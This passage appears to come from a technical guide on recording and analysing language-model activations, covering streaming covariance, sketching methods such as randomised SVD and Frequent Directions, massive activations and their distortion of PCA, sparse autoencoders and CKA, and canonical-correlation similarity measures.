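Shuffling all 20.48 million rows of $X$ would not change the mean or covariance, so the totals contain no information about the order of tokens or which document each came from. They also don't contain individual tokens, so they cannot be used to find the token at the extreme of a component or that token's nearest neighbours. Two tight clusters can have the same covariance as one smooth cloud. The totals don't preserve percentiles either, so the clipping that Cagnetta and Acevedo applied to their activations would have to be done before adding the activations to the totals.

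Combined totals can't be separated later, so a researcher who suspects that the first position will distort the results should keep separate totals for first positions, chat markers and ordinary tokens, and merge them as needed. Document means are also worth keeping because, together with the overall covariance, they give the split into $C_{\text{between}}$ and $C_{\text{within}}$. They take 164 MB per layer at 32 bits.

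Some questions can be answered with only a few numbers per token. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) reduced each token to the angles between its states at successive layers and ran PCA on the resulting table. In Pythia-410M, 99.6% of tokens formed one cluster, with similar updates throughout the middle layers. The other 0.4% largely stopped changing in those layers, and the ones the team checked were the first tokens of documents. Averaging the angles across tokens would have hidden this small cluster. For the running example, the same table would take 2.6 GB at 32 bits instead of 5.4 TB.

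### Randomised SVD

The covariance matrix itself takes a lot of memory when rows are very wide. For example, if a researcher joins each token's 32 layer states into one row of 131,072 numbers to find directions that extend across layers, the covariance matrix has 17 billion entries and takes 69 GB at 32 bits per entry. Most of that matrix is unnecessary if only the leading 100 components matter.

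Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, describe a method that finds the leading $k$ components without forming either square matrix. It works as follows for an $n \times d$ matrix $X$:

1. Draw a $d \times 2k$ *test matrix* $\Omega$ of independent normal random numbers.
2. Compute $Y = X\Omega$. Each column of $Y$ is a random mixture of the columns of $X$, in which directions with large singular values have the most weight.
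3. Multiply $Y$ by $X^{\mathsf T}$ and then by $X$, and repeat this $q$ times, usually once or twice. These *power iterations* raise the influence of each singular value from $s_i$ to $s_i^{2q+1}$. With $q = 1$, a direction that was twice as strong as another becomes eight times as strong.
4. Find a matrix $Q$ whose columns are orthogonal, have length one and span the same space as the columns of $Y$.
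5. Compute the small matrix $B = Q^{\mathsf T}X$, with $2k$ rows and $d$ columns.
6. Compute the ordinary SVD $B = \tilde U \Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$ and set $U = Q\tilde U$. The columns of $V$ approximate the principal components.

The extra columns of $\Omega$ make the random mixtures more likely to cover all the leading directions. Halko and colleagues use $2k$ columns here to simplify the analysis, but they report that $k + 5$ or $k + 10$ are often enough.

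The best possible approximation of rank $k$ has error $s_{k+1}$, the first singular value it leaves out. The randomised approximation $\hat X = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$ has expected error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X - \hat X \rVert \le \left[1 + 4\sqrt{\frac{2\min(n,d)}{k-1}}\right]^{1/(2q+1)} s_{k+1},$$

where the norm is the largest singular value of the difference. With $d = 131{,}072$ and $k = 100$, the factor in front of $s_{k+1}$ is at most 207 without power iterations, 5.9 with one and 2.9 with two. The large drop from 207 to 5.9 explains why a power iteration is worthwhile when singular values decay slowly. Keeping only the first $k$ of the $2k$ components adds at most another $s_{k+1}$ to the bound, and Halko and colleagues found this second bound pessimistic in their numerical experiments.

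The randomised method makes $2(q+1)$ passes over the data, one for each multiplication by $X$ or $X^{\mathsf T}$. With $q = 1$, the four passes take about 105 million multiplications per token, compared with 17 billion for the full covariance. But if the activations are not on disk, each pass requires running the model on all the documents. Four runs of an 8-billion-parameter model take 32 billion multiplications per token, which is more than the 25 billion for one run plus the full covariance. In that case the randomised method saves memory but not computation. At a width of 4,096, it isn't worth using for PCA, because the exact covariance fits easily in memory and needs only one pass.

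Power iterations also amplify rounding errors. If $s_1$ is 1,000 times $s_{100}$, one iteration increases the ratio to a billion. That exceeds the seven or eight digits of 32-bit arithmetic, so the hundredth direction is lost to rounding. Making the columns orthogonal again after every multiplication prevents this. The step is easy to omit, but it matters especially for language models with one dominant direction.

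### Incremental PCA and Frequent Directions

*Incremental PCA* needs only one pass over the data. It keeps the current top $k$ components, scaled by their singular values, and appends each new batch to them as rows. It then computes the SVD of this small matrix and discards everything after the $k$-th component. This can lose a direction that is slightly too weak to survive in any one batch, even if its total over all batches would have put it in the top $k$.

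*Frequent Directions*, which Liberty (2012), in *Simple and Deterministic Matrix Sketching*, introduced, limits this loss. The algorithm keeps a *sketch*, a matrix $B$ with $\ell$ rows and $d$ columns. When the sketch is full, it computes the SVD and subtracts the smallest squared singular value from all the squared singular values. At least one row becomes zero and makes room for new data. Every direction in the sketch pays the same amount at each step, so no single one can lose much before the total runs out. Ghashami, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Frequent Directions*, prove that for every unit vector $v$ and every $k < \ell$,

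$$0 \le \lVert Xv\rVert^2 - \lVert Bv\rVert^2 \le \frac{\lVert X - X_k\rVert_F^2}{\ell - k},$$

where $X_k$ is the best rank-$k$ approximation to $X$. With $\ell = 200$ and $k = 100$, the sketch underestimates the variance in any direction by at most 1% of all the variance outside the top 100 components. For rows of 131,072 numbers it takes 105 MB instead of 69 GB.

Sketches from different machines can be merged. Ghashami and colleagues show that no method with the same guarantee can use substantially less space. As with randomised SVD, the guarantee applies to $X$ as supplied, so the researcher should first subtract a mean estimated from a preliminary sample. Otherwise the strongest direction is likely to be that of the mean.

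### Random projection

Random projection shortens every vector but keeps all of them in order, whereas the methods so far merge the tokens. The researcher draws one $r \times d$ matrix $G$ of normal random numbers with variance $1/r$ and stores $Gx$ instead of each vector $x$. Since $G$ doesn't depend on the data, the program can apply it from the first token onwards.

The *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma* states that $r$ on the order of $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to preserve the distances among $n$ points to within a relative error $\varepsilon$. To use it, one needs the constant. For a single pair of points, the ratio of the projected squared distance to the original one follows a chi-square distribution with $r$ degrees of freedom, divided by $r$. A standard bound puts the probability that this ratio is off by more than $\varepsilon$ at no more than $2\exp(-r(\varepsilon^2/4 - \varepsilon^3/6))$.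 There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and the total probability of failure is below 1 if

$$r \ge \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}.$$

A matrix that preserves every pair then exists, although a much smaller failure probability requires a somewhat larger $r$. For all 20.48 million tokens, the formula gives 3,885 dimensions at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, slightly fewer than the layer's 4,096, and 14,430 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Even for the 10,000 last-token states, it gives 7,895 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Below an error of about 19% for all tokens, or 14% for one token per document, the bound exceeds the layer's width and the researcher gains nothing from it. *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) observes that the original vectors are already an exact solution in $d$ dimensions.

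Better mathematics will not change this much. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved that the smallest sufficient dimension in the worst case is, up to a constant factor,

$$\min\left\{d,\; n-1,\; \frac{\log(2+\varepsilon^2 n)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this logarithm is about a fifth smaller than $\ln n$ (13.6 instead of 16.8). Jain's linear map also depends on the data, so a program cannot choose it before the first token arrives. Real activations may need fewer dimensions than the worst case, and *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2021) lists bounds that depend on the statistics of the input vectors.

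The lemma is also stricter than most analyses require, because it bounds the error for all 210 trillion pairs. For a typical pair, the standard deviation of the relative error in squared distance is $\sqrt{2/r}$. With $r = 512$ that is 6%, and storage falls by a factor of eight, to 21 GB per layer. This is accurate enough for broad comparisons of distance but not for ranking neighbours whose distances differ by only a few per cent. The error is relative to the whole squared distance, so if one direction accounts for 99% of it, a 6% error is six times the contribution of all other directions combined.

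The other way to shorten each vector is to store only its leading PCA coordinates. Gritta, Xue and Lampouras (2025), in *DReSD*, built a system that speeds up text generation by looking up earlier contexts with similar hidden states. They fitted PCA on about a million sampled token states and cut vectors of 4,096 to 5,120 numbers down to 64. The 64 coordinates kept 30–40% of the variance, but retrieval quality (mean reciprocal rank, where 100 is perfect) was 93.6, compared with 94.2 at 128 dimensions and 85.5 at 32. The result depended on normalising the states before and after PCA. Another task may depend on the variance that was discarded.

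### Recording the activations

Most recording software uses *hooks*, which are functions attached to a component of the model that run whenever the component produces an output. The researcher attaches a hook to each layer and runs the documents through the model with gradient computation switched off. Each hook receives the activations for the current batch, removes padding, and either updates the running totals or copies the activations to disk.

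For open-weight models in PyTorch, TransformerLens and nnsight provide named places to read activations from, called *hookpoints*. A layer can have several, including one at the output of its attention step. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) released a library called Hookbox and trained one lens at each of 482 hookpoints in LLaMA-3.3-70B, six per layer plus two. At the same density, the running example would have 194 hookpoints and produce 33 TB of activations.

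Inference engines, which companies use to serve models quickly, are harder to record from. They gain speed by replaying fixed sequences of GPU operations, known as CUDA graphs, and ordinary PyTorch hooks do not run during a replay. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in for the vLLM engine that builds the copying step into the graph. A configuration file lists the layers and token positions to record, and the plug-in returns the states in memory or saves them to disk. Ko and colleagues advise hooking as few states as possible, because each one takes memory and time.

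vLLM also keeps a layer's hidden state and the residual as two separate tensors. *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, notes that the full residual stream is their sum, so a hook that saves just one of them records the wrong vector. A simple check catches errors of this kind. Pass the recorded state of the last layer through the model's final normalisation and output matrix, and compare the result with the model's actual predictions. The token count deserves a check as well, because some training setups compute each layer twice to save memory, and the hook then counts every token twice.

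Storing activations at lower precision also saves space. Rounding to bfloat16 introduces an error of up to 0.4%, but adds no error if the model already computes its residual stream in that format. Float16 has finer steps but cannot represent values above 65,504. Eight-bit storage halves the size again, to 84 GB per layer, but massive activations can make it inaccurate. If one entry is 1,000 and a single scale covers the whole vector, the steps are about 8 apart and every entry near 1 becomes zero. Storing the few extreme entries separately avoids this.

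### Storing, streaming or sketching

Recomputing activations can be faster than reading saved ones from disk. Processing 20.48 million tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about $3.3 \times 10^{17}$ operations, or 14 minutes on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion per second. Reading 5.4 TB of saved activations at 5 GB per second takes 18 minutes. Saving is faster if the researcher needs only one layer, which takes 34 seconds to read. Larger models also favour saving, because computation per token grows roughly with the square of the width while storage grows in proportion to it. So do long documents, because attention requires more computation per token as the context grows.

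| What to keep | One layer | 32 layers | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vector, 16 bits | 168 GB | 5.4 TB | Any analysis |
| Random projection to 512 numbers, 16 bits | 21 GB | 671 GB | Approximate distances, with all tokens in order |
| 100 random tokens per document, 16 bits | 8.2 GB | 262 GB | Any analysis that doesn't need neighbouring tokens |
| 64 PCA coordinates per token, 16 bits | 2.6 GB | 84 GB | Analyses of the leading directions, with all tokens in order |
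| Mean and covariance, 64 bits | 134 MB | 4.3 GB | PCA and other measures built on covariance |
| Frequent Directions, 200 rows, 32 bits | 3.3 MB | 105 MB | Leading directions only |

Storing every activation makes sense when a researcher will analyse one or a few layers repeatedly, or when the work requires many passes over the raw vectors, such as training sparse autoencoders from a shuffled buffer. For a survey of all layers, streaming the covariance is the better default at today's widths. Even for the four-row state of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 28,672 numbers per token, the covariance matrix takes up 3.3 GB per layer at 32 bits. Sketching becomes necessary when each row joins activations from so many layers or positions that the $d \times d$ covariance matrix no longer fits in memory.

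A streaming run should also save the sample of 100 tokens per document, so that the researcher can look at individual tokens when a component or an eigenvalue seems odd. The researcher can also use the sample to check the streaming code for mistakes, since computing the sample's covariance directly and by streaming should give the same matrix up to rounding, whatever the batch size.

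## Checking for a few directions that dominate the variance

The covariance matrix gives the share of a layer's variance that lies along PC1. With eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$, the share is

$$w_1 = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

If a layer used 4,096 dimensions evenly, each direction would account for about 0.02% of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shares between 70% and 99.9% for the top direction in the middle layers of ten language models, which they attribute to massive activations. In such layers, any measure that weights directions by their variance mostly describes that one direction.

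### Which entries and tokens are massive

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call a single entry of the activation vector massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden state. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, a middle layer holds about 40,000 numbers, and at most four of them are massive. The largest magnitude is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2.

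Massive entries always fall in the same few columns of the activation matrix (columns 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B), but the tokens they occur at depend on the model. They occur only at the first token in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, and at the first token and the first period or newline in LLaMA2-7B. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, they can also occur at other delimiters and at words such as "and" or "of". *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports them at positions 0, 20 and 21 of one input.

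*Outlier features*, which are columns with large values at many tokens, are a separate problem from massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found ten in LLaMA2-7B, none of which is among the two columns where the model's massive activations occur. Dropping a few tokens can remove massive activations from the data, but not outlier features.

### How early layers write them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations to one or two early feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. In Llama and Qwen models, such a block computes two linear maps of the token's normalised state $h$ and passes one of them through a smooth gate function. It then multiplies the two entry by entry and maps the product back to width $d$. For tokens with massive activations, the gate function changes almost nothing, so each output entry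 is a quadratic function of $h$. In the affected entries, one direction $s$ dominates that function. Normalisation gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, so

$$\text{output}_k \approx g_k\,(s^{\mathsf T}h)^2 = g_k\, d\cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and the unit vector $s$, and $g_k$ is a gain specific to entry $k$. A token whose state has a cosine of 0.5 with $s$ receives 25 times the output of a token with a cosine of 0.1. The affected entries share nearly the same $s$, which explains why they grow large together and in nearly fixed ratios. The residual stream then carries the large values through the middle layers, until one or a few late blocks add values of similar size and opposite sign.

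The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every document. This map turns the token's representation towards $s$. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Delimiters attend mostly to themselves in early layers and end up in a similar state.

Researchers still disagree about the details of how massive activations emerge. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they emerge in a single layer. But *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an assumption behind an earlier 2026 explanation holds approximately in only one of six models. It attributes the onset to a single entry of the feed-forward block's input becoming large enough, or in some models small enough.

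### Their link to attention sinks

An *attention sink* is a token that attracts attention regardless of its content. Before each attention step, normalisation divides a token's state vector by its length, so a few huge entries push all the others close to zero. Tokens with massive activations therefore enter the attention step as nearly the same vector, whatever the text. This gives attention heads a fixed place to send surplus attention.

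Sun, Chen and colleagues set LLaMA2-7B's massive entries to zero in the layer where they first appear, and its average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. When they set the entries to their average values instead, accuracy stayed within 0.01 percentage points of the original. The model depends on these entries, but they are nearly constant and carry little information about the particular text.

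Attention sinks do not require massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that adding a second normalisation at the output of each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Their measure of attention sinks hardly changed (46.0% to 44.7%), and language modelling improved slightly. Gating attention according to the current hidden state suppressed both massive activations and attention sinks. A researcher therefore can't assume in advance whether a new model has massive activations.

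### Effects on cosine similarity, PCA and CKA

Cosine similarity divides the inner product of two vectors by their lengths. Take two unrelated vectors of width 4,096 whose entries all have magnitude 1. Their cosine is about 0. If one entry is 200 in both vectors, the cosine becomes

$$\frac{200^2}{200^2 + 4{,}095} \approx 0.91,$$

although the other 4,095 entries are still unrelated. Timkey and van Schijndel showed in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate cosine similarity in this way. They found entries of up to 3,000 in GPT-2's penultimate layer, as Sun, Chen and colleagues recount.

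For PCA, the result depends on how many tokens are massive. Suppose the first token of each document lies $r$ times as far from the other tokens as a typical token lies from their mean. With $T$ tokens per document, the direction towards the first tokens holds a share of roughly

$$w_1 \approx \frac{r^2}{r^2 + T}.$$

With $r = 100$, the share is 99% for documents of 128 tokens but 1% for those of a million tokens. Longer documents reduce the share from a massive first token, but not from massive activations that recur at a constant rate.

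Delisle and Tan's measurements for Pythia-160M fit this pattern. PC1 accounted for 88% of the variance at 128 tokens, 67% at 512 and 33% in 2,049-token sequences packed with several texts. Their main results come from passages of at most 128 tokens, so the shares in those results are probably higher than they would be for long documents in the same models.

CKA weights each pair of components by the product of their variances. If the same tokens lie at the extremes of PC1 in both layers, and PC1 holds 90% of the variance in each, the score is at least about 0.99 even when all other components are unrelated. In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a CKA of 0.99 between middle layers of Qwen3-4B and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and found that a few massive dimensions dominated this score. Masking those dimensions lowered a related measure, the cosine similarity after projecting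 the smaller model's states to the larger width, from 0.88 to 0.29. The two models also score very differently on a mathematics benchmark (83% and 24%), but this gap does not prove the CKA score wrong, because models of different ability can have similar representations.

### Total error and content error

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by the fraction of variance it leaves unexplained (FVU). Let $x$ be an activation, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction and $\mu$ the mean activation. The total FVU is

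$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \mu\rVert^2}.$$

The error has one part along PC1 and one part at right angles to it, and their squared lengths add up. PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, and everything outside it, which Delisle and Tan call *content*, holds $1 - w_1$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

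In their experiments, the error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of all reconstruction error. Leaving out the first term gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 99.888%, so the content error should be about 893 times the total error. The measured ratio was 892. The autoencoder explains 99.96% of the variance but misses 33% of the content. Reproducing PC1 alone would explain 99.89% of the variance.

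### Unstable features at the top of the ranking

Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders per model on the same five million tokens, varying the random seed. Each autoencoder had a dictionary four times as wide as the activation and used at most 64 features per token. They ranked features by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set a feature to zero in the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if a dictionary from another seed contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

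| Model | PC1 share | Total error | Content error | Shared, whole dictionary | Shared, top 50 | Shared, top 50 without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 48% | 6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 47% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 63% | 6% | 92% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 62% | 4% | 95.5% |
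| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 49% | 13% | 83% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 47% | 47.5% | 81% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 58% | 87% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 58% | 92% | 94.5% |

The tenth model, Llama-3.1-70B, shared 38% of its top 50 features and 56% of its whole dictionary between runs. In seven of the ten models, the most important features recur less often than ordinary ones, although one would expect them to recur most reliably. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 27 of 50 features picked at random.

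The explanation is that PC1 has many equally good sparse reconstructions. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ any unit vector at right angles to it. The two features

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u$$

add up to $2\cos\theta\, v$, because their $u$ parts cancel. Every choice of $u$ and $\theta$ works, so each seed can settle on different features. Delisle and Tan call these features *tiles*. Each model had 38 to 106 of them, about 1% of its active dictionary, and at most 2.6% of them recurred. Setting one tile to zero leaves the $u$ part of its partner uncancelled. Deleting only the parts outside PC1 reproduced 88–100% of the loss increase in four of the models.

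If this explanation is right, penalising large feature activations should help, because partly aligned features need larger activations to produce the same PC1 component. In GPT-2, such a penalty raised sharing in the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the content error stayed within 1% of its previous value.

The size of the effect also depends on how researchers define importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a GPT-2 feature's activations with other positive values of the same feature instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 features were shared even without correction. In Pythia-1.4B, the same replacement gave only 27.5%. Ignoring the first position when ranking GPT-2's features raised the shared percentage from 5.5% to 70% without retraining.

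### Removing PC1 and adding it back

Their correction, called *PC1 bypass*, subtracts the PC1 component from each centred activation, trains the autoencoder on the rest and adds the component back to the output:

$$\hat{x} = \mu + \mathrm{SAE}\bigl((I - vv^{\mathsf T})(x-\mu)\bigr) + vv^{\mathsf T}(x-\mu).$$

The language model still receives the signal it needs for its attention sinks, but the autoencoder no longer uses features to represent that signal. A standard autoencoder used about 63 of its 64 active features to represent PC1 at massive tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

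Bypass made the top features much more stable, as the last column of the table shows. It improved accuracy by a large amount only in Qwen-2.5-7B, where content error fell by 34%, from 33% to 22%. In the other eight models in the table, content error fell by 0.8–4.9%. With bypass, inserting the reconstruction into Qwen-2.5-7B also did 44% less damage to its predictions, compared with 0.6–10.6% less in the other models. Part of the improvement comes from storing one additional number per token, but 99.4% of Qwen's reduction in content error remained when bypass was limited to 64 numbers in total.

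Bypass does not make the dictionary as a whole more reproducible, with 44–68% of all features shared afterwards. Accuracy at classifying text from 20 selected features stayed within one percentage point of the standard result. Another test measured how well a second language model could predict when a feature is active from a written description of that feature. With bypass, scores for the top features rose in GPT-2, Qwen and the Pythia models but fell in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's tiles are active almost only on the start marker, a pattern that is presumably easy to describe.

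An existing dictionary can be corrected with less work by excluding from the ranking any features whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This removed at most 4% of features, and the new top 50 had sharing rates of 77.5–96%. The correction doesn't change the reconstruction, so the content error has to be reported separately.

### The check, step by step

1. Compute $w_1$ at every layer, leaving out padding. In Pythia-160M, it is 10% after the first layer, 93% after the fourth, 45% after the eleventh and 6% after the final normalisation.
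2. Drop the first real token of each document and recompute $w_1$. Then drop all special tokens and recompute it again.
3. If the share is still high, look at the tokens furthest out along PC1 and the columns with the largest weights in it. Drop activations longer than about ten times the median length and recompute.
4. Choose a remedy that suits the question, and report the results with and without it.

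With separate running totals, the second step needs no further pass over the data, and the third can use the saved sample of tokens.

Delisle and Tan carried out the second step on passages of up to 128 tokens:

| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
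| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, dropping one position removes the dominance. In Pythia-160M, PC1 still holds 88% of the variance afterwards, so other tokens must be responsible too. Llama-3.1-8B can behave either way, depending on whether the software adds the start marker. In Gemma-2-2B, dropping index 0 of the array left most of the dominance in place, while dropping special tokens removed most of it, probably because padding on the left had moved the start marker to a later index.

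Removing unusually long activation vectors often works when dropping the first position doesn't. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, removing the 0.8% of vectors that were more than five times the median length lowered the first principal component's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%.

There is no established threshold for a harmful share. If the method reconstructs PC1 perfectly, the content error is $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported error, so it is twice as large at a share of 50% and ten times as large at 90%.

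### What each remedy may destroy

Delisle and Tan compared several remedies as preparation for training autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B. They reversed each transformation before measuring the error on all tokens.

| Preparation | Total error | Content error | Prediction loss with reconstruction inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040% | 32.3% | 2.505 |
| PC1 bypass, 64 numbers in total | 0.025% | 20.2% | 2.465 |
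| Centring and scaling each activation to length one | 0.059% | 47.4% | 2.656 |
| Leaving out very long activations in training | 31.5% | 25,329% | 2.866 |
| Whitening | 0.096% | 19.6% | 2.465 |

*Excluding tokens* is the simplest remedy for describing ordinary text, and it leaves the remaining activations unchanged. However, the result doesn't describe the excluded tokens. The autoencoder trained without long activations had a content error on them of 253 times the content variance. Its error on ordinary tokens was 34%, compared with 28% without filtering, although filtering slightly reduced this error in the three other models tested.

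Removing columns also deletes whatever those columns encode at ordinary tokens. It works only if the dominant direction lies in a few columns, which the researcher has to find separately for each model. Even when removing columns improves a measurement, it may not improve training. When Yang and colleagues masked the massive dimensions in a loss that trained one model to match another's hidden states, the final mathematics score fell from 11.3% to 5.6%.

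*Removing PC1* takes away one direction and keeps all tokens. In eight models, removing it changed the accuracy of classifiers trained on averaged activations by at most 0.02 percentage points. But PC1 contains some information about the text. In Gemma-2-9B, a linear regression on the full activation explained 97% of the variance in a token's log position, but only 68% after PC1 was removed. Studies of position should therefore keep PC1 or analyse it separately.

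*Standardising* can mean scaling each row or each column. Scaling each row to length one limits the influence of massive tokens but discards differences in length between activations. Scaling each column to unit variance keeps the massive tokens but compresses ordinary variation in massive columns. If one token in 2,048 has an entry 1,000 times the ordinary spread, the column's standard deviation is about 22 times that spread, so ordinary tokens look almost constant in the scaled column. Column scaling also gives columns that contain mostly noise as much weight as any other.

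*Whitening* rescales every principal component to equal variance, which makes PCA on the result meaningless. Estimating the weakest components also requires many more independent samples than dimensions, and whitening amplifies errors in those estimates. Delisle and Tan limited this amplification by adding a small constant to each variance before dividing. Whitening gave the lowest content error in Qwen-2.5-7B, but its total error was 2.4 times that of the standard autoencoder.

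All of these remedies belong in the analysis, not in the running model. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 coefficient with its overall mean during a forward pass, Qwen-2.5-7B's prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44, while removing a random direction left it at 2.59. Replacing the coefficient with its mean at each token position restored normal performance in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, where PC1 acts almost as a constant at each position. In Qwen the loss was still 4.44, so its PC1 also varies from text to text in a way that affects its predictions.

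## Measuring how similar two representations are

Two networks can do the same computation in different coordinates. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, changes the activation matrix but not the network's output, so a similarity measure should ignore such a swap. Measures differ in which other changes they ignore, and this largely determines whether researchers can compute them for millions of tokens.

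Below, $X$ and $Y$ are activation matrices with centred columns and widths $d_X \le d_Y$. Row $i$ of $X$ and row $i$ of $Y$ come from the same token or document.

### Canonical correlation and its variants

CCA finds one linear combination of the columns of $X$ and one of the columns of $Y$ whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the samples. That correlation is $\rho_1$. It then finds the best pair of combinations uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on, until it has $d_X$ correlations. They are the singular values of

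$$(Y^{\mathsf T}Y)^{-1/2}\; Y^{\mathsf T}X\; (X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1/2}.$$

This expression contains only matrices whose size depends on the widths, so streaming totals are enough to compute it. Researchers usually report the mean of the correlations or the mean of their squares.

CCA gives every direction the same weight, regardless of how much variance it accounts for. Raghu and colleagues' *singular vector CCA* (SVCCA) first reduces each layer to the top directions that together account for 99% of its variance. This rule can fail badly in language models. In the layer of Qwen-2.5-7B where PC1 accounts for 99.9% of the variance, SVCCA would keep only that direction.

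*Projection-weighted CCA* (PWCCA) keeps all directions but takes a weighted average of the correlations:

$$\rho_{\text{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \lvert\langle h_i, x_j\rangle\rvert .$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$, and $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical combination of these columns, scaled to length one. A combination gets more weight if many neurons in $X$ resemble it. The weights come only from $X$, so swapping the two layers can change the score. Kornblith and colleagues point out that PWCCA is closely related to linear regression. If the weights use squared inner products and the average uses squared correlations, the result is the share of variance in $X$ that a linear regression on $Y$ explains.

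### Why ignoring every linear map fails

There is a good argument that a similarity measure should ignore all invertible linear maps. If a layer's activations change from $X$ to $XA$ and the next layer's weights change from $W$ to $A^{-1}W$, the next layer's output stays the same. However, Kornblith and colleagues proved that once the width reaches the sample count, such a measure gives all full-rank representations the same similarity to any given representation.

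Take two layers $X$ and $Y$ with $n$ samples, width $d \ge n$ and rank $n$. The $n$ rows of $X$ are linearly independent, so adding $d-n$ suitable rows makes an invertible $d \times d$ matrix $X_+$. The same works for $Y$ and gives $Y_+$. Now set $A = X_+^{-1}Y_+$, which is also invertible. Then $X_+A = Y_+$, and the top $n$ rows of this equation are $XA = Y$. For any third representation $Z$,

$$s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).$$

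The score would be the same whether $Y$ were another layer, another network or a table of random numbers. Centring the columns lowers the maximum rank to $n-1$, so the problem starts one sample earlier.

With 2,000 documents and a width of 4,096, every canonical correlation between any two full-rank layers is therefore 1. More documents reduce this effect only gradually. With 10,000, the expected mean squared correlation between unrelated layers is still about 0.41 ($4{,}096/9{,}999$).

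Kornblith and colleagues also argue that a measure discards useful information if it ignores all linear maps. Networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components, and distances between samples depend mostly on these. Such a measure gives the same score whether two networks match only in their large components or only in their small ones. They therefore want a measure to ignore rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale, but not the stretching of individual directions.

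### Centered kernel alignment

CKA compares the two tables of similarities between samples instead of comparing neurons. With the centring matrix $H = I - \frac1n \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}$, the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) of two Gram matrices $K$ and $L$ is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}.$$

It is large when the pairs of samples that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other. CKA divides by the values each layer has with itself, which puts the score between 0 and 1. The factors of $(n-1)^2$ cancel, which leaves

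$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(KHKH)\,\operatorname{tr}(LHLH)}}.$$

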